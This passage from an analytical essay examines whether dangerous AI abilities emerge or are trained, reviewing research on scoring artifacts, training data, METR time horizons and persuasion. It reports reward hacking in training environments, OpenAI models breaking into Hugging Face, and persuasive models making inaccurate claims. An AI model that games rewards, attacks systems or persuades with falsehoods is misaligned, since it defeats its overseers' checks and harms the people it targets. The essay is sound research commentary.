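Even $1 billion is small next to the cost of computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. But a growing share of this computation is used to have models practise these tasks, and Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute recent major gains to that practice. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI convinced that models generalise poorly and that developers will need to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years.

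These purchases show that developers deliberately train for many abilities, but they don't show how many of those abilities are dangerous. The people Barber and Denain consulted mostly described programming and office work. ChinaTalk reports that developers also buy environments for cyber and biology, but gives no spending figures for either.

### Emergence and responsibility

Many critics also object to calling dangerous abilities emergent because the term can make a decision look like a natural event. People who think of such an ability as something like an earthquake may watch for it and prepare without asking who made the decision and why. Just Security, for example, discusses how governments and companies should manage Mythos and "other emergent, potentially harmful AI capabilities", but if Millidge is right, Anthropic trained for the ability in question.

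*The System From Nowhere*, from the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, makes the most direct case that developers' choices produce dangerous abilities. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several newspapers reported that the models had gone "rogue". According to the article, OpenAI had optimised a model for cybersecurity and coding, removed its safeguards against hacking, and tested it on a machine with a live network connection. It argues that OpenAI's developers "trained a model to find exploits and then acted surprised" when it found them, and that calling the model rogue hides these decisions and the people who made them.

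The charge covers both a capability and a propensity. Training a model to find exploits explains why it could break into a company's systems, but does not fully explain why it attacked that company. OpenAI could be responsible for both, since it chose the safeguards and the network connection, but it may have planned the ability without foreseeing the attack.

Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, treats the question as a legal one. A network has abilities that its individual parts lack, but only in the weak sense that a building provides shelter although no single brick does. Kim accepts that developers cannot fully predict what a network will do, but argues that training still causes its abilities. Kim therefore concludes that the law should focus on the human causes, even when they are spread across many people and far removed from the harm. Khlaaf and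 West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that companies' frameworks for evaluating capabilities let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

People who call abilities unexpected do not necessarily excuse developers. Anderljung and colleagues used the "unexpected capabilities problem" to argue for regulating developers more strictly. A developer who releases a model that may have unknown dangerous abilities has also made a decision, and can be responsible for it wherever the abilities came from.

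### Choosing data without knowing the result

The main objection to this position is that a developer can choose data without knowing what a model will learn from them. Betker's own observation supports this objection, because his models absorbed patterns that nobody had picked out. Even if the dataset determines everything, its effects can be a surprise when nobody has read it.

Surprises occur even in training environments, which developers design much more deliberately. The people Barber and Denain consulted consistently named reward hacking as a top concern. This happens when a model earns the reward without properly doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may look up a later version of the software that already contains the fix. Designers often have to revise an environment many times to prevent this. Models can also find useful methods that nobody specified,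 as DeepSeek-R1 did.

Defenders of this view can answer that developers could know more than they do, especially about training tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Each task has a stated goal and a check that somebody designed, so a developer could sort them and identify any that involve attacking software. Nobody could examine trillions of tokens of pretraining text so closely. Sorting would not reveal everything, since a task labelled as bug repair can also make a model better at finding bugs to exploit. But a developer that bought tasks in breaking into computers should expect the model to become better at it.

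## Whether abrupt jumps are real, and whether they can be predicted

In many of the examples that researchers published in 2022, test scores stay near chance as models grow and then climb steeply. If dangerous skills appear this way, a developer could make a model somewhat larger and find that it can suddenly do something harmful. Later research suggests that some of these jumps come from how researchers score their tests, while others are real changes inside individual models. Researchers have found it much easier to forecast broad progress than progress in any one skill.

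### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered an explanation for the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected. A model's chance of producing each correct token may rise smoothly with size, but a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make the model's improvement look sudden.

Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

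p^L.

For a task of ten steps, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. As p increases, the average number of correct steps rises evenly, but the share of the same answers with all ten steps correct stays close to zero until p reaches about 0.8, and then climbs fast.

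To connect this to size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss falls as a power law as the number of parameters grows. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the chance of a perfect answer is also

e^(−L × loss).

If an answer is again ten tokens long, and each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss per token, then the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.03 per cent to 2, 14 and 37 per cent as the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss falls by the same proportion at each step.

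Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so the test will probably miss its ability. Large gaps in size between models have a similar effect. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues studied had four sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so any steep climb in performance between those two would look like a single step.

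### Testing the explanation on published results

Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. When they required an exact match, the ability to get four- or five-digit answers right seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. Performance improved steadily with model size when they instead counted the changes needed to correct each answer. After generating many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave exactly correct answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

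Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models in which researchers had reported jumps, so they used published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of jumps. In a list of jumps that one of the 2022 researchers had labelled by hand, more than 92 per cent appeared under just two methods. One was exact match, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. That percentage would also be high if BIG-Bench simply used these two methods more than others, but a further test avoids this problem. When they rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, using a measure that depends on the exact probability the model gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

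The researchers also created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly with size when they measured average error. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

Some jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and results for about ten model families, or about 88,000 possible combinations, so a few are likely to show a sharp rise by luck.

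These results show that a steep graph alone is poor evidence of a sudden change in a model, but they do not rule such changes out. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

### Tasks that allow no partial credit

For some dangerous tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the right one. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a hospital's network has not broken in. If the tenth step causes the harm, a smooth rise in the number of completed steps should do little to reassure the hospital. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score may depend on what people care about.

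Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that for tasks such as scientific breakthroughs, any success would be transformative, and a higher success rate would matter much less. A small increase in a test score could therefore make a very large practical difference. Lewis concludes that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, like the degrees on a thermometer. If so, there may be no neutral way to decide whether one model was a big jump from the last.

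The formula still helps with such tasks because it suggests that testers can get an early warning by scoring the steps as well as the outcome. A model that completes eight steps in ten may have a low success rate today but need only a modest improvement to become dangerous. The amount of warning depends on the length of the task. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time succeeds in 13 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent, it succeeds in 37 per cent. In this example, a forecast of per-step accuracy that is wrong by one percentage point makes the predicted success rate wrong by a factor of almost three.

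Attackers can also try more than once. If an attack has ten steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, a single attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 times, but 1,000 independent attempts have a 62 per cent chance of at least one success. If attempts are easy to repeat and nobody notices the failures, the danger arrives earlier, and more gradually, than a test of single attempts suggests. Real attacks fit the formula only loosely, because a capable model can correct its own mistakes and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps at once.

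### Jumps that remain under a smoother score

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell whether a second attempt would have turned out the same. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times. Each run had its own random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. In one task, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

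At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. Suppose the share is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four successive sizes. The most common result switches from failure to success between the second and third sizes, although the share grows steadily. A researcher who trained only one model per size might see a jump at any of them, or a success followed by a failure at a larger size.

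Zhao and colleagues checked whether the models' split into separate groups was another effect of scoring. They replaced exact match with a measure that has no cutoff, the loss on the worst token of each answer, and the models still formed separate groups. On this task, each model had either learned a general method or failed to learn it.

The researchers also found a real minimum size. Models with a single layer, however wide, never learned to add numbers longer than those they had trained on, though they added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. In the experiments that varied depth, successful runs first appeared with three layers. Most runs at that size still failed, so a graph of typical results would have made the threshold look too high.

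In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Training a language model from scratch dozens of times is very expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a finished model 80 times and trained each copy further. The new training data mixed news text with practice questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, none of which were used for testing. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups. Above 20 per cent, all 80 performed at about the level of guessing or better. A model three times the size consistently reached that level with only 10 per cent.

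More relevant data therefore had much the same effect as a larger model. This supports the view that abilities come from data, but it also shows that developers have limited control over them. At the 10 per cent setting, all 80 copies had the same data, design and training settings, yet the researchers could not have predicted which would succeed. However, the skill was mostly following a format, and resetting two parts of a finished model only approximates training it again.

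Baherwani and colleagues studied small models from the Pythia family and found the same randomness in when a skill appeared during training. They found abrupt jumps in copying a sequence, completing a pattern, and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to. Scoring does not explain these jumps, because they also appeared in the probability that a model gave to the correct next token, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

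A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. To find the cause of the jumps, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy saved just after a jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. It already had most of what the task required but lacked a way of finding the relevant tokens.

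In artificial tasks, the researchers could make those tokens harder to find. One task used rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended on its neighbours in the previous row. With 512 cells in a row, a model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right cells, it learned the task almost immediately. Changing how a model is trained can therefore make a skill appear earlier without any increase in scale. However, all the Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters, and nobody knows whether skills as complex as hacking depend on a bottleneck like this one.

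Berti and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey of the field that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others. Both the original claim and the reply that jumps are only an illusion are too broad.

### Forecasting one skill

Developers can try to predict a skill before training by first predicting the model's loss from the planned amount of computation, then predicting the skill from that loss. The first step works well. For the second, Du and colleagues (2024) proposed that a skill appears once the loss falls below a certain threshold, but the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that such thresholds cannot be exact. The training losses of their 80 copies of Qwen2.5 formed a single smooth cluster, while the copies' MMLU scores formed separate groups. Models with almost the same loss can therefore differ in whether they have a particular skill. Lourie and colleagues (2025) also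 concluded that scaling laws are unreliable for specific tasks.

Developers could also use fine-tuning to predict which abilities larger models will have. Zhao and colleagues cite Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that some abilities appear in smaller models if researchers fine-tune them directly on the task. The smaller models may have been large enough to learn the skill but seen too few examples of it. If a small model learns to find software flaws after a little fine-tuning, a larger one may learn to do so from ordinary training data. If even extensive fine-tuning fails, the skill is probably further off.

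Such a test shows what a model could learn, but not whether the next model will learn it by itself. It also requires the developer to build a small model with the dangerous skill. But it helps explain why abilities appear. If a few thousand examples can give a small model an ability that otherwise appears only in large ones, then the large models' size was making up for scarce data.

Even a perfect method for predicting a model's skills could often give only a probability. Developers usually train their largest model only once because of the cost. If 70 per cent of training runs at that size would produce a given skill, the developer cannot know before training whether its own run will be one of them. Even a developer that has studied its data closely therefore still needs to test the model during and after training.

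### Why totals are easier to forecast

Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for how single skills can change suddenly while overall progress is smooth. They suggest that a model learns a very large number of separate skills, each abruptly, and that the average over all of them changes smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues regard their own findings as support for this explanation.

Averaging can make the total number of skills a model acquires much easier to predict than whether it acquires a particular one. Suppose there are 1,000 skills and the next model has a 30 per cent chance of acquiring each, independently of the others. The expected total is 300, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5, so the total will fall between 271 and 329 about 95 per cent of the time. A forecaster can predict the total to within about 10 per cent, but can give only a 30 per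 cent chance for any one skill. Real skills share components, so models tend to acquire them together, which makes the total harder to predict than in this example.

### The trend in METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of overall progress is METR's time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task in a large collection takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve for each AI agent that relates task length to the chance of success. In a simple form,

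P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time the task takes a human, β sets the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon. A task of length h gives the agent a 50 per cent chance. The curve has the same form as the one for capabilities that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, a trend METR (2026) describes as smooth. Developers changed their methods a great deal in those years, including by making reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a standard stage of training. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought it plausible that so much new reinforcement learning would cause a jump, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Progress did speed up, with the doubling time falling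 from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but he saw no very large jumps.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, estimate that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. No developer planned this curve task by task, and developers did not coordinate to produce it.

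The growth rate is the most reliable part of METR's time horizon measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times, about as large as the differences between individual people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would leave the growth rate unchanged because it multiplies all the horizons by the same amount.

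At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts estimated dates by a little over four months. Estimates for a single model can be much less certain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress at that rate.

The straightness of the line also depends partly on the choice of human time as the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

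### When forecasts of the trend fail

A regular trend can change speed. Someone who assumed in March 2025 that the one-hour horizon would double every seven months would have expected about 7 hours by November 2026 and 27 hours in late 2027. The horizon reached 27 hours about a year earlier than that. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

Experts have made similar mistakes with much more information. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who had since joined METR reported that predictions made on 14 January for 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though the range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Greenblatt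 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate.

The trend is also a poor guide to which tasks a model can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for AI agents on the company's own research work. Between March and October, the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent. But the rate varied by type of work: 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them, and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. No one could have predicted these differences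 from the rise in the overall rate.

Models are particularly weak at tasks without a clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend overstates progress on real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Both criticisms are about how far the trend applies, not whether it is regular on tasks a program can check.

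A government can therefore reasonably plan for models that complete much longer software tasks within a year or two, though the timing could be off by many months. It cannot tell from the trend which model will first be able to attack a particular type of industrial control system. A horizon of 27 hours is an average over a set of tasks, so a model with that horizon may still fail at some tasks that take a person an hour.

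### How a chosen skill can appear suddenly

How abruptly an ability appears is not sound evidence of whether anyone planned it. In the MMLU experiment, Zhao and colleagues deliberately trained the models on practice questions of the same kind as those in the test, yet some copies suddenly succeeded and others failed completely. Reinforcement learning can also produce abrupt jumps, because a model learns nothing from a task until it has succeeded at least once and may then improve quickly.

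Unintended abilities can also develop gradually. In the experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, models' predictions of reoffending improved steadily with model size, although the developer had never tried to teach them this skill.

METR's trend is equally ambiguous. Its regularity might reflect a process that continues whatever developers decide, but thousands of separate decisions to buy training tasks, hire engineers and add computing power could also produce a smooth curve if total effort grows steadily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to the second explanation. It finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted and where a program can check the answers. On a test that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration, though it had only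 about a year of earlier data for comparison. To find out whether a developer chose a particular skill, an investigator needs the training data and the list of training tasks.

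## How far skills can be traced to training data and training methods

Researchers who have a model's training data can trace a skill to it in two ways. They can estimate which documents contributed to one of the model's answers, or they can train several models on different data and compare what they can do. Both methods have linked skills to what developers put in, but often in ways that nobody would have noticed by reading the data beforehand.

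### Tracing answers to documents

The exact way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. This is far too expensive for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L.

Here L is the model's loss on the document, and f is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the answer. ∇ marks the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the current parameters. Roughly, a document has a large influence if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. A score of 1 means the document multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7.

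An influence function's estimate is imperfect even in very simple cases. Suppose a model consists of a single number, the average of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, which is 12. Without the 20, the average would be 10, so the true influence of the 20 is 2. The influence function gives 1.6, which is the distance between the 20 and the current average (8) multiplied by the point's share of the data (one fifth).

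Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the technique to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple maths questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

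For 55 per cent of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents included one that contained the answer, compared with 30 per cent for the larger model. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Documents elsewhere in the sample did contain answers to many of the intermediate steps, but they had little influence.

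Documents that demonstrated a method had much more influence. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included explanations of the calculation in code or mathematics for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers were different.

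Dangerous skills may follow the same pattern, though this study covered only simple mathematics. A model might learn the name of a toxic compound from a few documents that someone could find and remove, but it might learn to reason about how a program handles memory from thousands of ordinary tutorials, each of which contributes very little.

The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may have missed rare documents that mattered more. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the top documents were clearly relevant. They also ignored the effects of fine-tuning. To check the method, they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

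A more serious limit of the method is that ranking a full pretraining collection for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself. Influence functions can therefore help explain an ability someone has already found, but they are not a practical way to list a model's abilities in advance.

### Changing the mixture of data

Experiments that vary the training data give better evidence of cause, because the researchers control what differs between models. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models to find out how training on computer code affects other skills. Developers had long included code in the training data even for models they did not intend for programming, such as PaLM and Gopher.

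In one experiment, researchers trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from zero to 100 per cent. Programming ability rose steadily with that share. Reasoning in ordinary language was best with 25 per cent code, at 3.4 per cent above the model trained without any, but was 18.3 per cent worse when the data was all code. Factual knowledge fell as code displaced other text, by 3.4 per cent at 25 per cent code and by 31 per cent at 75 per cent code.

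A gain of 3.4 per cent is small, and some of it could be chance because there was only one model at each setting. Other experiments in the study found larger effects. Models trained first on code, or on an even mixture of code and text, and then mostly on text did 8 to 9 per cent better on reasoning than a text-only model. The quality of the code also mattered. Among models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the web code with verified synthetic problems improved reasoning by 9 per cent and programming by 45 per cent.

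Better reasoning was thus a by-product with an identifiable source, the code in the training data. A developer who added code only to improve programming would also have got better reasoning, but could hardly have known the best proportion of code without running such experiments.

*To Code, or Not to Code?* does not explain why code helps. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) offers a plausible but unproven explanation for a different by-product, which is that some small models readily produce tool calls, the structured commands an AI agent uses to operate other software. A tool call is mostly brackets, quotation marks, colons and short names, which are very common in code and rare in prose. On this account, a model whose pretraining data was 65 per cent code would produce this format readily.

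Training data can also give a model a much more general ability, such as learning from examples in a prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that this ability came from a feature of language called burstiness. Burstiness means that a word such as "mitochondria" is absent from most texts but appears many times in a few.

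To test this, the researchers trained small models on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth that the model had to label. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could look up its label in the sequence instead of remembering it from earlier training. The researchers then tested the models on unfamiliar characters with arbitrary labels, which the models had to look up in the sequence.

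The models learned to do this only when the same characters appeared in clusters and the data contained many rare characters. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 strengthened the ability but made the models worse at remembering fixed labels. Models could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the same proportions as words in natural languages.

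The model's design also mattered. Transformers, the type behind most current language models, acquired the ability, but recurrent networks, an older type, never did when trained on the same data. According to Berti and colleagues, later research found that the ability is also sensitive to changes in the data and can be temporary.

Learning from a prompt follows from the bursty human language in the training data and from the developers' choice of the transformer, but no developer planned it or made language bursty in order to train AI. Two model designs learned different things from the same data, which does not fit Betker's claim that the dataset alone determines behaviour.

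### Practice on the kind of task in the test

A model can also seem to gain an ability because its developer trained it on the kind of task a benchmark uses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating by training on leaked test questions. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, or choose data sources by their effect on benchmark scores, as the K2-Horizon team did.

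Researchers compared 56 pretrained models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of multi-step math problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than earlier ones, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 math problems. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved far more from this fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

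Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU was skill with its multiple-choice format. They had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag, two tests normally scored by which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

This affects the jump on MMLU that Wei and colleagues reported. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues located the point at which scores start to rise by fitting the curve

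A = r + α · max(0, log C − log c),

where A is accuracy, r the score from guessing, C the pretraining computation, c the amount at which improvement begins, and α the rate of improvement after that. For the older models, improvement began at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples it began at 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation had explained 63 per cent of the variation in scores, and it now explained 95 per cent.

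Most of the apparent jump had therefore disappeared, although the smallest models still did no better than guessing. The remedy that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, a smoother scoring method, had not removed the jump.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when different question formats began to work during pretraining. Sentence completion worked after 70,000 training steps, multiple choice after 99,000, and multiple choice with negated questions only after 868,000. Facts that were available in one format were often still missing in another. A sudden rise in scores on multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge may therefore mean only that the model has learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

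For agents, developers now create this kind of practice on purpose. *Skill2Env* (2026) describes a method for generating training environments from a list of skills. Fine-tuning on these environments improved a model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with all four kinds of scaffolding the researchers tried. The design of the tasks mattered as well as their number. Training on 500 examples from tasks the researchers had made harder helped more, on average, than training on 500 from the original tasks.

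*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items to look for copies and close paraphrases. Such a check can reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers, but it does not measure how much of a score comes from practice on similar tasks.

### Scale and training compared: political persuasion

Persuasion is on Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities, and researchers have directly compared how scale and deliberate training affect it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, a model argued for an assigned position. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Participants rated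 their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

The team gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, to isolate the effect of scale. They also tried two methods of training for persuasion. One fine-tuned a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model, called a reward model, predicted would change the person's mind the most.

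| Change | Average gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining computation, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the pretraining computation, models with identical post-training | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, added to open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, added to companies' finished models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
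| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.43 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and prompting raised it by up to 27 per cent. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about equal in scale and differ in their post-training. At 1.59 points of persuasiveness for each tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times the computation to match the difference between the two versions. With the reward model, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

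Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-term gains in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training and prompting than from scale. Their results support that conclusion for the leading models. But the models they tested differed in computation by a factor of more than 10,000. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, a factor of 10,000 adds up to 6.4 points, which is more than the gain from any single method in the table. Scale therefore seems to account for much of the difference in persuasiveness between very small and very large models.

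The largest gain from post-training is not evidence of planning either, because the comparison does not show whether OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive or to improve something else. The researchers did try to increase persuasiveness, and one of their two methods barely worked.

The most persuasive conversations were dense with factual claims, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. Many of those claims were wrong, and when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Given the link between claims and persuasion, a model that quickly produces relevant information, as any developer of a general assistant wants, is also well equipped to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues expected for this reason that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders,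 and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it now outperforms experts in written conversation.

### Facts that no document states

A model may learn a dangerous fact by combining hints from many documents, even if the developer searches the training data for that fact and finds nothing. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) demonstrated this kind of learning with harmless examples.

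In one task, researchers gave five real cities invented names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements, about 5,000 per city, describing where these cities were relative to known cities. One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No statement identified City 50337 as Paris.

That distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second known city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points at most, and a third distance usually identifies the right one. The researchers made this harder by adding random errors to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model therefore had to combine many rough measurements with the geography it had learned in pretraining.

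When the researchers asked which city each invented name stood for, the model was right 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It also often picked a typical local food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries. It probably worked out the locations during fine-tuning, because the original GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead.

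In another task, the researchers trained models on the results of individual coin flips. One coin landed heads 70 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, and telling them apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 trained copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, though the two models may also differ in other ways.

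A model might infer a dangerous fact in the same way as it inferred the unknown city. A developer could remove every document that describes a hazardous laboratory technique but leave standard protocols that together imply it. However, the experiment made the inference unusually easy by giving the models thousands of consistent statements about a few objects and no irrelevant text. Even so, the models were unreliable and struggled with more complicated patterns. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. They made that judgement more than two years ago, and models have improved a great deal since.

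Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite several 2025 studies that also suggest models can infer general knowledge from its components. But they consider it an open question whether unsafe abilities can develop in practice from harmless data that has passed a filter, and they know of no theory that reliably predicts which abilities will emerge.

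Inspecting training data is therefore much better at showing what a model might know than at ruling anything out. Inspectors who find instructions for a weapon have good reason to test whether the model learned them. But if they find none, they would still have to consider what the remaining documents imply together and whether general tutorials teach the method. Inspection is also an unreliable guide to a model's propensities, since narrow training can have broad effects that nobody intended.

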